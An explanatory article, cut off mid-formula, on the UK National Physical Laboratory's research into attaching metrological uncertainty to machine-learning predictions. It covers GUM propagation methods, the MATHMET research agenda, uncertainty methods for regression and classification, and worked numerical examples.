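# The UK National Physical Laboratory's research on uncertainty in machine learning

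## What NPL does, and what measurement uncertainty means

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. Each country has one such institute, which keeps the national measurement standards and links them to the International System of Units. Other laboratories and firms check their instruments against these standards. NPL was founded in 1900, and its main site is in Teddington, south-west London. Its staff include data scientists who work on machine learning, in which computer models learn the relation between inputs and outputs from examples instead of using equations written by a scientist, as older models do.

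NPL's scientists want to know whether a machine-learning model's prediction can come with a statement of uncertainty that meets the standards for measurements, and how anyone could test that statement. The prediction might be a temperature, a blood pressure or the type of land cover in a satellite image. In a review of NPL's work, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), Adel, Bilson and colleagues write that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty. Their example is a doctor, who cannot make an informed decision from a test result without knowing its margin of error.

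*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that a metrology institute suits this job because it is independent of the companies that build the systems and already specialises in following measurement information from a primary standard to the point of use. The paper also acknowledges that NPL has less money and fewer staff than a large technology company, and that its insistence on rigour can make it slow. NPL expects regulators and specialist bodies to handle the continuing certification of AI products.

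### An estimate and its uncertainty

Suppose someone measures the length of a room with a tape and gets an estimate of 5.00 m. The tape's markings are slightly off, the tape sags, and a second reading might be 4.99 m, so a range of values around 5.00 m is reasonable. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of those values. This parameter is usually a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty is 0.01 m and the values follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard uncertainties, or about 0.02 m, of the estimate. The person can then report a 95% coverage interval of 4.98 m to 5.02 m.

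The interval is useful only if the tape's metre is the same length as the metre everyone else uses. Metrologists ensure this through traceability, which is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each with its own uncertainty, that links the result to a reference standard.

Often the quantity someone wants is not the one they can measure directly. If the person with the tape wants the floor area, they also measure the width (4.00 m, again with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 m) and multiply. The multiplication is the measurement model, the function that turns input quantities into an estimate of the quantity wanted. The rules for carrying uncertainty through it are in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), the international guidance on evaluating and reporting measurement uncertainty. Its basic method treats the model as a straight line close to the estimates.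 For a model y = f(x₁, x₂) with independent inputs,

u(y)² = (∂f/∂x₁)² u(x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² u(x₂)²

where u stands for standard uncertainty and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes with that input. The area changes by 4 m² per metre of length and by 5 m² per metre of width, so its standard uncertainty is √((4 × 0.01)² + (5 × 0.01)²), or about 0.064 m². The estimate is 20.00 m² and the 95% interval runs from 19.87 m² to 20.13 m². The word "independent" matters here. If most of the 0.01 m comes from a tape that has stretched, both readings err in the same direction, the formula needs an extra term for the correlation, and the standard uncertainty of the area rises towards 0.09 m².

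As NPL explains in *Data science for the SI*, this approach assumes a model that is linear or that the user can linearise, and a companion guide adds a Monte Carlo method for non-linear models in general. The user draws a random length and a random width from their distributions, multiplies them, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard uncertainty, and the middle 95% of them form the coverage interval. The two methods agree closely for the room, but they differ where the model curves sharply. For example, suppose y = x², with x estimated at 0 and a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The derivative at 0 is 0, so the linear formula gives an uncertainty of zero, while the sampled values of y average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of about 0.014.

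NPL both uses these documents and helps produce them. It supports the international committee that publishes the GUM and contributes worked examples and new guides, including one on developing and using measurement models.

### When the model comes from data

So far the function f has been known, as when the area of a rectangular room is its length times its width. Adel and colleagues describe cases where the measurement model is instead a trained machine learning model, such as a neural network. One could in principle write the network out as equations, but these generally have no straightforward physical meaning. One should still be able to trace its inputs back to some measuring device. NPL's scientists use such models where the physics is too complicated to work through. In one of their examples, hydrophones record noise levels in the ocean, and learned models help forecast those levels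 and show how human activity affects them.

Suppose an app estimates floor area from a single photograph, after training on thousands of photographs of rooms that surveyors had measured with tapes. A GUM-style calculation could still propagate the noise in the camera's pixels through the trained network, but it would miss most of what can go wrong. Two rooms of different sizes can look alike from the doorway, and no model could then tell them apart from the picture. This is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with a better model. If the training photographs included hardly any attics, the app's answer for an attic will depend on chance details of training. This is model (epistemic) uncertainty, which covers doubt about the model's form and parameters, and more photographs of attics would reduce it. Adel and colleagues think that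 it is often larger in learned models than in physics-based ones. Errors in the surveyors' measurements also affect the network's parameters, because the app is trained on those areas.

A common way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty is to compare several plausible models, adding the average of the noise variances they predict to the variance of their estimates. Suppose five networks, each trained slightly differently, estimate the area of the same room at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 m², and each predicts a noise variance of 4. The variance of their estimates is 2, so the total variance is 6 and the standard uncertainty is about 2.4 m². This total can be too small if the networks agree on a wrong estimate, as they may for an attic if none of them was trained on attics.

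A measurement can remain traceable when it relies on a learned component, at least in a favourable case. A thermocouple infers temperature from a voltage, and it drifts when exposed to high temperatures. NPL developed a self-validating version containing a small metal ingot with a known melting temperature, so it can recalibrate itself whenever the ingot melts. People used to find the onset of melting by eye, on a plot of the indicated temperature. As Adel and colleagues report, an NPL algorithm now finds it automatically and attaches an uncertainty. Unlike a deep neural network, this method has a physical reference, the melting point, and a model with only a handful of parameters, each with a meaning that an engineer can check.

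### MATHMET and its research agenda

NPL does much of this work with other institutes through MATHMET, the European Metrology Network for Mathematics and Statistics. The network began in June 2019 and is one of twelve under EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes. Its members are 15 national metrology institutes or designated institutes (bodies that a country names to look after particular standards) and one partner organisation. Its main public document is a ten-year research agenda. Version 1.0, *Strategic Research Agenda* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2023), appeared in July 2023, and version 2.0, *Strategic Research Agenda 2023–2033* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026. The authors come from institutes in eight countries, including Portugal and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

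NPL says it led the writing of the agenda's section on AI. It has 7 of the 21 names on the first version's author list and 10 of the 29 on the second's, more than any other institute, with Germany's PTB next. These numbers are consistent with NPL's claim but don't prove it, because the lists don't record who wrote which part.

In the first version, Heidenreich and colleagues reported that no good practice guide or standard directly addressed uncertainty evaluation for machine learning. They argued that the GUM's techniques suit models that people understand well, and that deep neural networks are too large and too hard to analyse for those techniques to apply directly. Existing methods for neural networks typically assumed that the predicted quantities were independent and normally distributed, and that the model fitted equally well everywhere. Most also ignored what was already known about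 the uncertainty of the data. For a metrologist this is a serious omission, because a calibration laboratory often knows the uncertainty of every value it supplies and which errors the values share, as with the stretched tape.

Machine learning researchers tend to divide uncertainty into two kinds, data and model, whereas metrologists prefer to itemise its sources. The agenda calls for an account that covers the training inputs and outputs, how well the training data cover the range of cases, the structure of the network, the settings of the training procedure and the resulting weights. NPL had already published seven requirements for methods of evaluating uncertainty in machine learning in 2021.

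The other challenges concern trust in the model itself. Metrology's existing methods assume that a model generalises, meaning that it stays reliable on new data, but this is in doubt for a learned model. Research on robustness (whether predictions hold up when the data are disturbed) had dealt almost entirely with predicting categories (classification), while metrologists mostly need to predict numbers (regression). Methods for explaining a network's predictions were similarly skewed towards images. Laboratories also often have no true answer to check a model against.

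The roadmap divides the work into four sub-topics and two periods. The table gives its main steps, and what changed between the versions.

| Sub-topic | 2023–2027 | 2028–2033 | Changes in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty quantification | Requirements for each field of application; methods for regression and classification; ways to carry through, and combine, uncertainty from test data, training data and the model | Non-normal and correlated errors; learning without labelled examples; models with built-in physics | Adds inverse problems, automated pipelines, active learning and a critical evaluation of existing deep learning methods; drops transfer learning |
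| Generalisability and robustness | Metrics that allow for uncertain data; tests with disturbed or unfamiliar inputs; benchmark datasets | Robustness to changes in the training data and settings; transfer learning | None of substance |
| Explainability | Explanation methods for regression and for data other than images; benchmark datasets | Networks that are explainable by design | New name (it was "interpretability"); adds a critical evaluation of existing methods, and explanations of where uncertainties come from |
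| Quality framework | Guidance on datasets, model choice and training; a framework for verification and validation | Reproducibility, auditability and a standard interface for benchmarking and certification | Adds a framework for validating uncertainties, and guidance on synthetic data; drops formal verification |

Solving an inverse problem means working back from an observed effect to its cause. In active learning, the algorithm selects which new examples people should label. Transfer learning reuses parts of one trained model in another. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

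The steps for 2023–2027 hardly changed between the versions. Most of the additions are in the later column. Two of them call for a critical look at methods that researchers already use, and another concerns how to validate the resulting uncertainties. The authors now seem less worried about a shortage of methods than about whether the available ones work.

Heidenreich and colleagues also removed the remark that no guide or standard on the subject existed, but this doesn't mean that anyone has since written one. The standards they mention instead deal with the trustworthiness of AI in general, and mostly supply concepts and definitions. In one passage they replaced the statement that nobody had systematically investigated metrology's requirements with a milder one about the need to do so, but they left the original wording in another.

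Version 2.0 also has a progress table, in which NPL appears often. The entries include a proposal to extend the GUM to nominal properties (those with unordered categories as values), methods for carrying uncertainty through models that are already trained, a treatment of classification with uncertain training data, and frameworks for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. NPL also takes part in QUMPHY, a joint European project on signals from wearable heart monitors, which accounts for several more entries. Every step for 2023–2027 has at least one entry, but an entry can fall far short of completing the step. For instance, the first explainability step was to adapt explanation methods from classification to regression and from images to other kinds of data. The progress listed for it is the use of such methods on classification tasks in medical imaging, where they were already strong.

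MATHMET has also produced quality management tools for the data, software and guidelines that come out of research. For data and software, the user fills in an interactive risk assessment, which gives an "integrity level" from 1 (such as a prototype for internal use) to 4 (safety-critical software). The level determines which checks go into the quality plan, from requirements to release and maintenance. For guidelines, the user fills in a checklist instead. The tools are not specific to machine learning. Heidenreich and colleagues see an added difficulty in machine learning because the software and the training data jointly determine what the model does, so quality management has to cover both together.

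EURAMET expressed similar wishes in its calls for research proposals, which included the topics "Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning" in 2022 and "Machine learning for metrology" in 2023. A call invites bids, so listing a topic there doesn't show that anyone received funding for it.

### Funding and the Centre for AI Measurement

Public money pays for most of this research. The UK government funds NPL's core work through its National Measurement System programmes. The European Partnership on Metrology, which the EU and the participating countries finance together, funds joint projects such as QUMPHY. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funds the British partners in these projects.

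The Centre for AI Measurement is a newer and separate undertaking. NPL announced on 29 January 2026 that it would lead the Centre, as part of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, and the official launch was in Teddington on 10 November. According to the award notice on Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, the government awarded NPL the contract without a competition, for £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026.

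The Centre's subject is wider than uncertainty in predictions. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes new tools for testing AI systems and research on how to evaluate them, with a focus on highly capable ones. Most of NPL's uncertainty research concerns more modest models that turn sensor readings or images into a quantity or a category. The two overlap in the Centre's methods, which include defining what is being measured and quantifying uncertainty, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. Defining what is being measured is easy for a thermocouple but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot.

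The Centre ran a call for evidence until 9 October 2026 to help it choose its first problems (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). In arguing for better testing, Crick takes a view close to a metrologist's, that someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know the test conditions and the uncertainty in the results as well as the score.

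## Uncertainty in numerical predictions

Instruments on different satellites often give slightly different readings for reasons that nobody fully understands. Adel and colleagues note that scientists have used learned models to correct one instrument against another. This is a regression problem, like most uses of machine learning in metrology.

In *Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning*, Thompson, Jagan and colleagues (2021) ran numerical tests on Gaussian processes, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, three existing methods for attaching an uncertainty to a numerical prediction. They used the results to draw up requirements for any such method, then judged the three against them.

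### How the three methods produce an uncertainty

A Gaussian process starts from a large family of possible curves. The user chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. The most popular one, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart, and a length scale controls how quickly. Each training point then makes some curves more probable and others less so. For a new input x₀, the result is a normal distribution with

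mean = k₀′(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀′(K + σ²I)⁻¹k₀

Here y lists the training outputs, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, k₀ holds its value between the new input and each training input, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and the prime marks a transpose. The variance is its value before seeing any data, minus the reduction due to nearby training points. With a single training point at x = 0, a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard uncertainty is 0.10 at x = 0, 0.48 at x = 0.5 and 1.00 at x = 3, where the training point has almost no effect.

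Monte Carlo dropout works with an ordinary neural network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on a few of them. In the Monte Carlo version, the user leaves dropout on when making predictions. The same input goes through the network perhaps 100 times, with different neurons switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the estimate, and their spread is the uncertainty.

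To make a deep ensemble, the user trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network gives an estimate and a noise variance. The five networks that estimated a room's floor area earlier were a small deep ensemble, and the user combines the outputs here in the same way.

Uncertainty estimates from different methods can differ greatly where data are scarce. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The methods were tested on artificial curves, with no training data in the middle of the range. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's intervals stayed about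 equally wide everywhere, whether the training set had 15, 50 or 150 points. In a two-dimensional version, the region without training data contained a pattern of ripples. Dropout's predictions there were badly wrong, but its variance was no larger than elsewhere.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks with different random starting weights, the intervals widened in the gap in the data. Such networks make similar predictions where they have data but diverge elsewhere, which is also why deep ensembles work. This requires training several networks instead of one. Djupskås and colleagues tested small networks on simple problems, and they say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects dropout altogether.

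NPL's recent work in this area uses real signals. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, compared methods on photoplethysmography (PPG), which uses light on the skin to record changes in blood volume with each heartbeat. *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks* (2025) describes how the trade-off between accurate predictions and well-calibrated uncertainties depends on the settings the user chooses.

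### Seven requirements

Thompson and colleagues listed seven requirements: low model bias, generalisability, capture of random effects, capture of insufficient data, propagation of input uncertainty, a principled method and scalability. Adel and colleagues later gave the reasons for each.

Low bias and generalisability concern the model itself, since nobody can trust the uncertainty of a model that is wrong. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the misfit looks like noise, and nothing in the calculation reveals that the line has the wrong shape. The GUM similarly requires users to correct the result for every significant systematic effect they recognise. A very flexible model has the opposite problem. It can pass through every training point, noise included, and then do badly on new data. The usual remedies, such as penalising large weights, all add some bias, so a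 model can't satisfy both requirements perfectly. Adel and colleagues accept this, but want as little bias as possible when the uncertainty matters.

Random effects correspond to data uncertainty, and insufficient data to model uncertainty. A method that ignores random effects assumes that a correct, noise-free model exists, which invalidates the evaluation. A method that estimates only the noise will be overconfident wherever the training data are sparse. The dropout intervals in the Norwegian experiments have this problem because they are flat and do not widen where there are fewer data.

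Metrologists would notice the propagation requirement first. Machine learning methods commonly treat the inputs as exact and assign all the noise to the output, but in a laboratory the inputs are measurements with known uncertainties. Propagating those uncertainties through the trained model isn't enough, because the model's weights are uncertain too. For simpler models, statisticians use errors-in-variables regression to account for noisy inputs. None of the three methods allows for noisy inputs in its usual form.

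The last two requirements, principle and scale, often conflict. A principled method gives an uncertainty with a precise meaning. Under the GUM, this is a probabilistic statement of what someone can reasonably believe about the quantity, which is why many metrologists favour Bayesian methods. A scalable method still works with large datasets and large networks. The Gaussian process is principled but scales poorly, because its matrix K has a row and a column for every training point. With 10,000 points, K has 100 million entries, and the standard calculation takes about a thousand times as long for ten times the data. Dropout only requires some extra runs of a trained network. However, the spread of its predictions depends on the share of neurons switched off, and nobody chooses that share to express a belief about the quantity they are measuring. The spread of an ensemble depends on random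 starting weights, which don't express such a belief either.

Adel and colleagues don't offer a way to resolve this conflict. They observe that researchers have mostly accepted less principled methods to reduce computation, and they ask that future methods be as principled as possible.

### Sending input uncertainty through a trained model

Thompson (2024), in *Analytical results for uncertainty propagation through trained machine learning regression models*, addresses only the propagation requirement. Thompson treats the trained model as fixed, with exact weights, and derives formulas for how much the output varies when the inputs vary. This is usually only part of a full evaluation, but it isolates the contribution of the input measurements and fits the GUM, which mostly deals with fixed models. It is sufficient when the quantity of interest is defined as the output of one particular model,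 because there is then no model uncertainty to add.

For a linear model, y = β′x, the output variance is

u(y)² = β′Γβ

where β holds the weights and Γ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Suppose that the weights are 2 and −1 and the inputs have standard uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2. If the inputs are independent, the variance is 2² × 0.1² + (−1)² × 0.2² = 0.08, and the output uncertainty is 0.28. If their correlation is 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the formula gains a term of 2 × 2 × (−1) × 0.01 = −0.04. The variance falls to 0.04 and the uncertainty to 0.20. With the stretched tape, correlation made the uncertainty larger. Here it makes it smaller, because the weights have opposite signs and the shared part of the errors partly cancels.

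This is a textbook result, as Thompson says, but it applies to several common machine learning methods that produce a linear model. These include ordinary linear regression, versions of it that penalise large weights, and linear support vector machines, which ignore training errors below some threshold.

Kernel models need more work. Gaussian processes, kernel ridge regression, kernel support vector machines and relevance vector machines all make predictions of the form α′k₀, a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. When the new input is uncertain, so are the similarities. Thompson's general result is

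mean = α′l

variance = α′Lα − (α′l)²

where l holds the average similarity to each training input, and L holds the average product of the similarities to each pair of them. For the RBF kernel, these averages have exact formulas when the inputs are normally distributed, or when they are independent and follow uniform or symmetric triangular distributions. Other researchers had already derived the normal and uniform cases for Gaussian processes. The triangular case is new, as is the extension of the fixed-model results to kernel ridge regression and support vector machines.

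Suppose the model has one training input at 0, a weight of 1 and a length scale of 1, so that its output is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1. The new input is 0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. As with y = x² in the previous section, the GUM's linear formula gives an output uncertainty of zero. The exact formula gives a mean of 0.89 and a standard uncertainty of 0.13.

Thompson applied the formulas to lithium-ion cells, which lose capacity as they age. Users typically replace a cell when it reaches 70–80% of its original capacity, but the old cell may still be good enough to store energy in a home. A buyer of a used cell would want to know its state of health, the fraction of capacity that remains. Measuring this directly requires a full charge and discharge, which is slow. It is quicker to measure the cell's impedance (its opposition to an alternating current) at many frequencies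 and use a trained model to estimate the state of health.

The data came from four laboratories and included 165 samples with a state of health above 75%. Fitting an electrical circuit to each set of impedance readings gave 12 coefficients, two of which, a resistance and a capacitance, were enough for the prediction. To find their uncertainty, Thompson ran 1,000 simulations of temperature fluctuations across a 1 K range for each sample and refitted the circuit each time. The coefficients were then the inputs to a Gaussian process and a quadratic model, which counts as linear because it treats the squares as extra inputs.

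On samples left out of training, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.074 for the quadratic model and 0.055 for the Gaussian process, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The samples only range from about 0.75 to 1, so an error of 0.074 is a large part of the range, although Thompson describes both errors as quite small. A buyer might not find the quadratic model very useful, but the experiment was meant to check the formulas, which hold however accurate the model is.

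Thompson checked the formulas against Monte Carlo sampling on 40 test samples. With 1,000 draws, the Gaussian process means differed from the exact ones by about 0.0001, and with a million draws by about 0.000003. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but not that the resulting uncertainties are large enough to account for the actual errors. They probably aren't, because they include the effect of temperature but leave out the calibration of the impedance meter, the time cells take to settle and any error in the fitted circuit.

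The formulas were faster than even 100 Monte Carlo draws for linear models with between 100 and 10,000 inputs, but they aren't always faster. For kernel models, the formula needs a calculation for every pair of training points, while sampling needs one for every training point in every draw. Sampling should therefore be slower once the number of draws exceeds roughly the number of training points. Thompson confirmed this pattern with Gaussian processes trained on 100 to 10,000 points from a wavy artificial curve also used in the 2021 report. By this rule, the formula is faster for the battery model, which had 124 training samples, if a user wants more than about 124 draws. With 10,000 training points, taking 1,000 draws would be faster than using the formula, but the user would have to accept a sampling error whose size can't be known in advance.

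The formulas also mostly give means and variances, not coverage intervals. The exception is a linear model with normally distributed inputs, where the output is normal too. In the bell-curve example, the usual interval of 1.96 standard uncertainties either side of the mean has an upper limit of 1.15, although the output cannot exceed 1. To get an interval, a user must either assume a suitable shape for the output distribution or go back to sampling.

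The results also don't cover neural networks or random forests (averages of many decision trees). Thompson (2022) announced a method for random forests in the abstract of a keynote, *Uncertainty-aware machine learning for metrology*, but in 2024 Thompson still listed exact formulas for both kinds of model as future work.

### Adding model uncertainty

A year later, Thompson (2025), in *Analytical results for combined data and model uncertainty for machine learning regression*, dropped the assumption of a fixed model. The method is a variance decomposition, which in its general form is

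Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The term Var(E[Y | X]) describes how far the average prediction moves as the inputs vary, and this is what the fixed-model formulas calculate. E[Var(Y | X)] is the model's own variance at each possible input, averaged over the inputs. For a Gaussian process, that variance comes from the formula given earlier. For a linear model whose weights have covariance matrix Σ and whose inputs have mean μ, the standard result is

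u(y)² = β′Γβ + μ′Σμ + tr(ΣΓ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To continue the example with weights 2 and −1, let the independent inputs have estimates of 3 and 4, and give each weight an independent standard uncertainty of 0.05. The inputs still contribute 0.08 to the variance. The weights add 0.05² × (3² + 4²) = 0.0625, and the last term adds only about 0.0001. The output uncertainty rises from 0.28 to 0.38. If the user has centred the inputs so that zero is the middle of the training data, the contribution from the weights grows with distance from that middle, much as the requirement on insufficient data demands.

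Thompson gives expressions for linear regression, Gaussian processes and some other models, and applies them to lithium-ion cells again. The results are still means and variances. In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Naples Federico II, offer a way to get intervals as well. They argue that users can apply the GUM directly only when model uncertainty is negligible, and that more or better training data won't always make it negligible.

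Angrisani and colleagues put one Monte Carlo simulation inside another. The user draws input values from their distributions and runs each set through the model. For every output, the user draws many possible model errors and adds each one to that output. The resulting values approximate the distribution of the quantity, and the user can calculate a mean, a standard uncertainty and a coverage interval from them. Angrisani and colleagues demonstrated this on the power output of an electricity plant and the charge level of batteries.

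The distribution of model errors can come from comparing the model's predictions with reference values, much as a laboratory calibrates an instrument. It can also come from dropout or a deep ensemble, but any weakness in those methods then carries over to the nested simulation. For example, if dropout understates the uncertainty where training data are missing, the simulation will give intervals that are too narrow there.

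### The self-validating thermocouple

The thermocouple from the previous section is an easier case, because the known melting point of the small metal ingot provides a reference value. When the furnace heats past that temperature, the melting metal absorbs heat and the thermocouple's reading stays almost level for a while. Suppose the ingot is copper, which melts at 1,084.6 °C, and the reading levels off at 1,081.6 °C. The thermocouple has then drifted by 3 °C, and the user can correct for the drift without taking the thermocouple out of the furnace.

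The plateau isn't perfectly flat. The ingot weighs less than a gram, and the measuring junction sits beside it instead of inside it. As Pearce, Tucker and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Miniature Phase Change Cells For In-process Self-validating Thermocouples*, the junction's temperature during melting is therefore a weighted average of the melting temperature and the temperature of the surroundings. If the surroundings had a weight of 10% and were 10 °C hotter than the ingot, the reading would be 1 °C too high. The error should be smallest when melting begins, because the surroundings are then still close to the melting temperature. This is why the method needs the onset of melting rather than any point on the plateau.

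When engineers located the onset of melting by eye, their answer could depend on the plateau's shape. *A Machine Learning Approach to Automation and Uncertainty Evaluation for Self-Validating Thermocouples* (2024), by Bilson, Thompson and colleagues, describes a learned model that first identifies a plateau by its characteristic shape, then estimates where melting begins and how uncertain that point is.

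On test data from CCPI Europe, the manufacturer that sells the thermocouple under licence from NPL, the model detected plateaus with 100% accuracy, up from 99% in a 2023 version of the work. Its predictions of drift had an R² of 0.99 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some of the data and tests it on the rest. R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so the typical error in degrees depends on how much the drifts varied. If their standard deviation were 5 °C, an R² of 0.99 would leave a typical error of 0.5 °C.

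These figures measure how well the model finds plateaus and predicts drift. They don't test its reported uncertainty, which would require counting how often its intervals contain the true onset. EURAMET gives a measurement uncertainty of less than 1 °C at temperatures above 1,300 °C for self-validating thermocouples of this type, but that figure describes the instrument, not the learned model. The uncertainty of a corrected temperature has to combine the uncertainty in the model's onset estimate with other contributions, such as the uncertainty in the ingot's melting temperature.

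## Uncertainty in class predictions

A model that predicts the land cover in a satellite image chooses between categories such as forest, cropland and grassland. Land cover is a nominal property, which means that its categories have no order and no distances between them, so a result such as "forest ± 2" would be meaningless. Blood group and biological species are also nominal properties.

The GUM gives little guidance on uncertainty in class predictions. As Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, a user can in principle apply its methods to any regression model, but those methods deal with quantities rather than classes. The one exception in the GUM series is a guide to conformity assessment, which shows how to calculate the probability that an item passes a test, such as whether the mercury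 in a water sample is below a limit. This is a classification into pass and fail, but someone sets the limit beforehand, so the calculation doesn't account for uncertainty in a rule that a model has learned from data.

### Does classifying count as measuring?

Under the third edition of the VIM, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, so a model that classifies land cover or identifies a blood group doesn't measure anything. However, the VIM treats properties that have an order but no unit as quantities, so a model that grades a cancer from stage I to stage IV does measure something.

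The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which is responsible for the VIM and the GUM, considered changing this for the fourth edition of the VIM. Its member organisations expressed strong opinions both for and against. The second committee draft, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), still limited "measurement" to quantities but widened the definition of "metrology" to include nominal properties, because most national institutes already work with them. JCGM later dropped the wider definition, and the draft that went to a vote, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps the existing definitions of both words.

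The draft adds a chapter of 20 entries on nominal properties. It calls finding the value of a nominal property an "examination" and gives most of the measurement terms a counterpart, such as examination uncertainty and examination traceability. JCGM took most of these from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. Under the draft, the uncertainty of a classifier's output would have an official name, though the output would not be a measurement.

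JCGM's two working groups also discussed redefining measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a value after measurement. This definition would apply more easily to classes than the present one, which refers to a spread of values. At a webinar in July 2025, two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification. The groups could not agree, and the old definition stayed, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

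At that meeting, in January 2026, JCGM sent the draft out for a six-month vote and decided to defer substantive technical comments to a later edition. The parallel vote among ISO and IEC members closed on 14 July. JCGM does not appear to have published a result or a fourth edition since then, and it next meets on 22 January 2027. Even if the members approve the draft, the dispute over the word "measurement" will continue.

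The working group for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that uncertainty in classification was relevant to its work. But its most urgent documents are on other subjects: worked examples, a correction to the main guide and a new edition of the Monte Carlo guidance. NPL's framework is therefore still a proposal for extending the GUM. The framework's calculations are the same whether the result is called a measurement or an examination.

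### Where the uncertainty comes from

Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a learned classifier:

1. Training data. The satellite's readings contain errors, and some of the land cover labels are wrong.
2. Class assignment. Two kinds of land can look the same in the measured wavelengths, so the inputs may not determine the class.
3. Choice of model. Someone picks a type of classifier, usually by testing a few, and another type might give different probabilities.
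4. Model parameters. Training on limited data leaves doubt about the fitted values, and a complex model may settle on one of several solutions.
5. New input data. The readings for the pixel that the user now wants to classify contain errors as well.

Model uncertainty comes from the choice of model and its parameters, and data uncertainty covers the other sources. Listing the sources separately makes it easier to see which ones a method leaves out. This whole breakdown assumes that the new data resemble the training data.

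### The full list of probabilities

The fullest statement of uncertainty about a continuous quantity is a probability distribution, which the standard uncertainty summarises. Bilson and colleagues propose the same approach for classes, with the full statement being the probability mass function (PMF), which gives the probability of every possible class. For one pixel, the PMF might be forest 0.75, cropland 0.20, grassland 0.04 and settlement 0.01. A user who wants something like a coverage interval can instead report a set of classes, here "forest or cropland" with a probability of 0.95.

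Some metrologists have questioned whether a nominal property can have a spread, since a spread seems to need distances between values. Bilson and colleagues answer by defining a distance that is 0 between a class and itself and 1 between any two different classes. The expected distance from forest is then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is the probability that the land is something else. This preserves the analogy, but it counts confusing forest with grassland the same as confusing forest with a town, which is unsuitable for many users.

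People often want a single number, if only to draw a map of where a classifier is unsure. Bilson and colleagues require that it is never negative, that it is zero only when one class has a probability of 1, and that it is largest when all the classes are equally likely. They scale each statistic so that this largest value is 1. The best known is entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

where K is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability of class k. The table compares it with four others, using three PMFs from the paper. A has two classes, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. B has six, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. C also has six, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. In the formulas, p̂ is the largest probability.

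| Statistic | Formula | A | B | C | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | K(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Every probability except the largest |
| Standard deviation from the mode | 1 − √(Σ(p̂ − pₖ)²/(K − 1)) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | No probability, but it barely separates B from C |
| Entropy (H) | −Σ pₖ log_K pₖ | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 | The special role of the predicted class |
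| Index of qualitative variation (IQV) | K(1 − Σpₖ²)/(K − 1) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.65 | The special role of the predicted class |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 1 − √(1 − IQV) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | The special role of the predicted class |

B and C give the same prediction with the same top probability. C is less uncertain, even though its top two classes are closer in probability, because the answer is almost certainly one of those two, whereas in B it could easily be any of the six. The variation ratio is the same for both, but entropy falls from 0.84 in B to 0.50 in C.

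Bilson and colleagues don't say which of the five statistics is best. Entropy is the usual choice in machine learning, but it gives 0.81 for A. Because A lies halfway between certainty and an even split, some statisticians think a good statistic should give 0.5, as three of the others do. None of the five depends on which classes share the probability, so C scores the same whether the class with probability 0.46 is a harmless alternative or the one a user most needs to know about.

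### Using a class in a later calculation

Land cover maps are inputs to other work, such as climate models and national greenhouse gas accounts. With more than two classes, nobody can recover the PMF from a summary such as entropy, so Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the whole PMF. If the later calculation gives a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each class, the combined result has

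mean = Σ pₖμₖ

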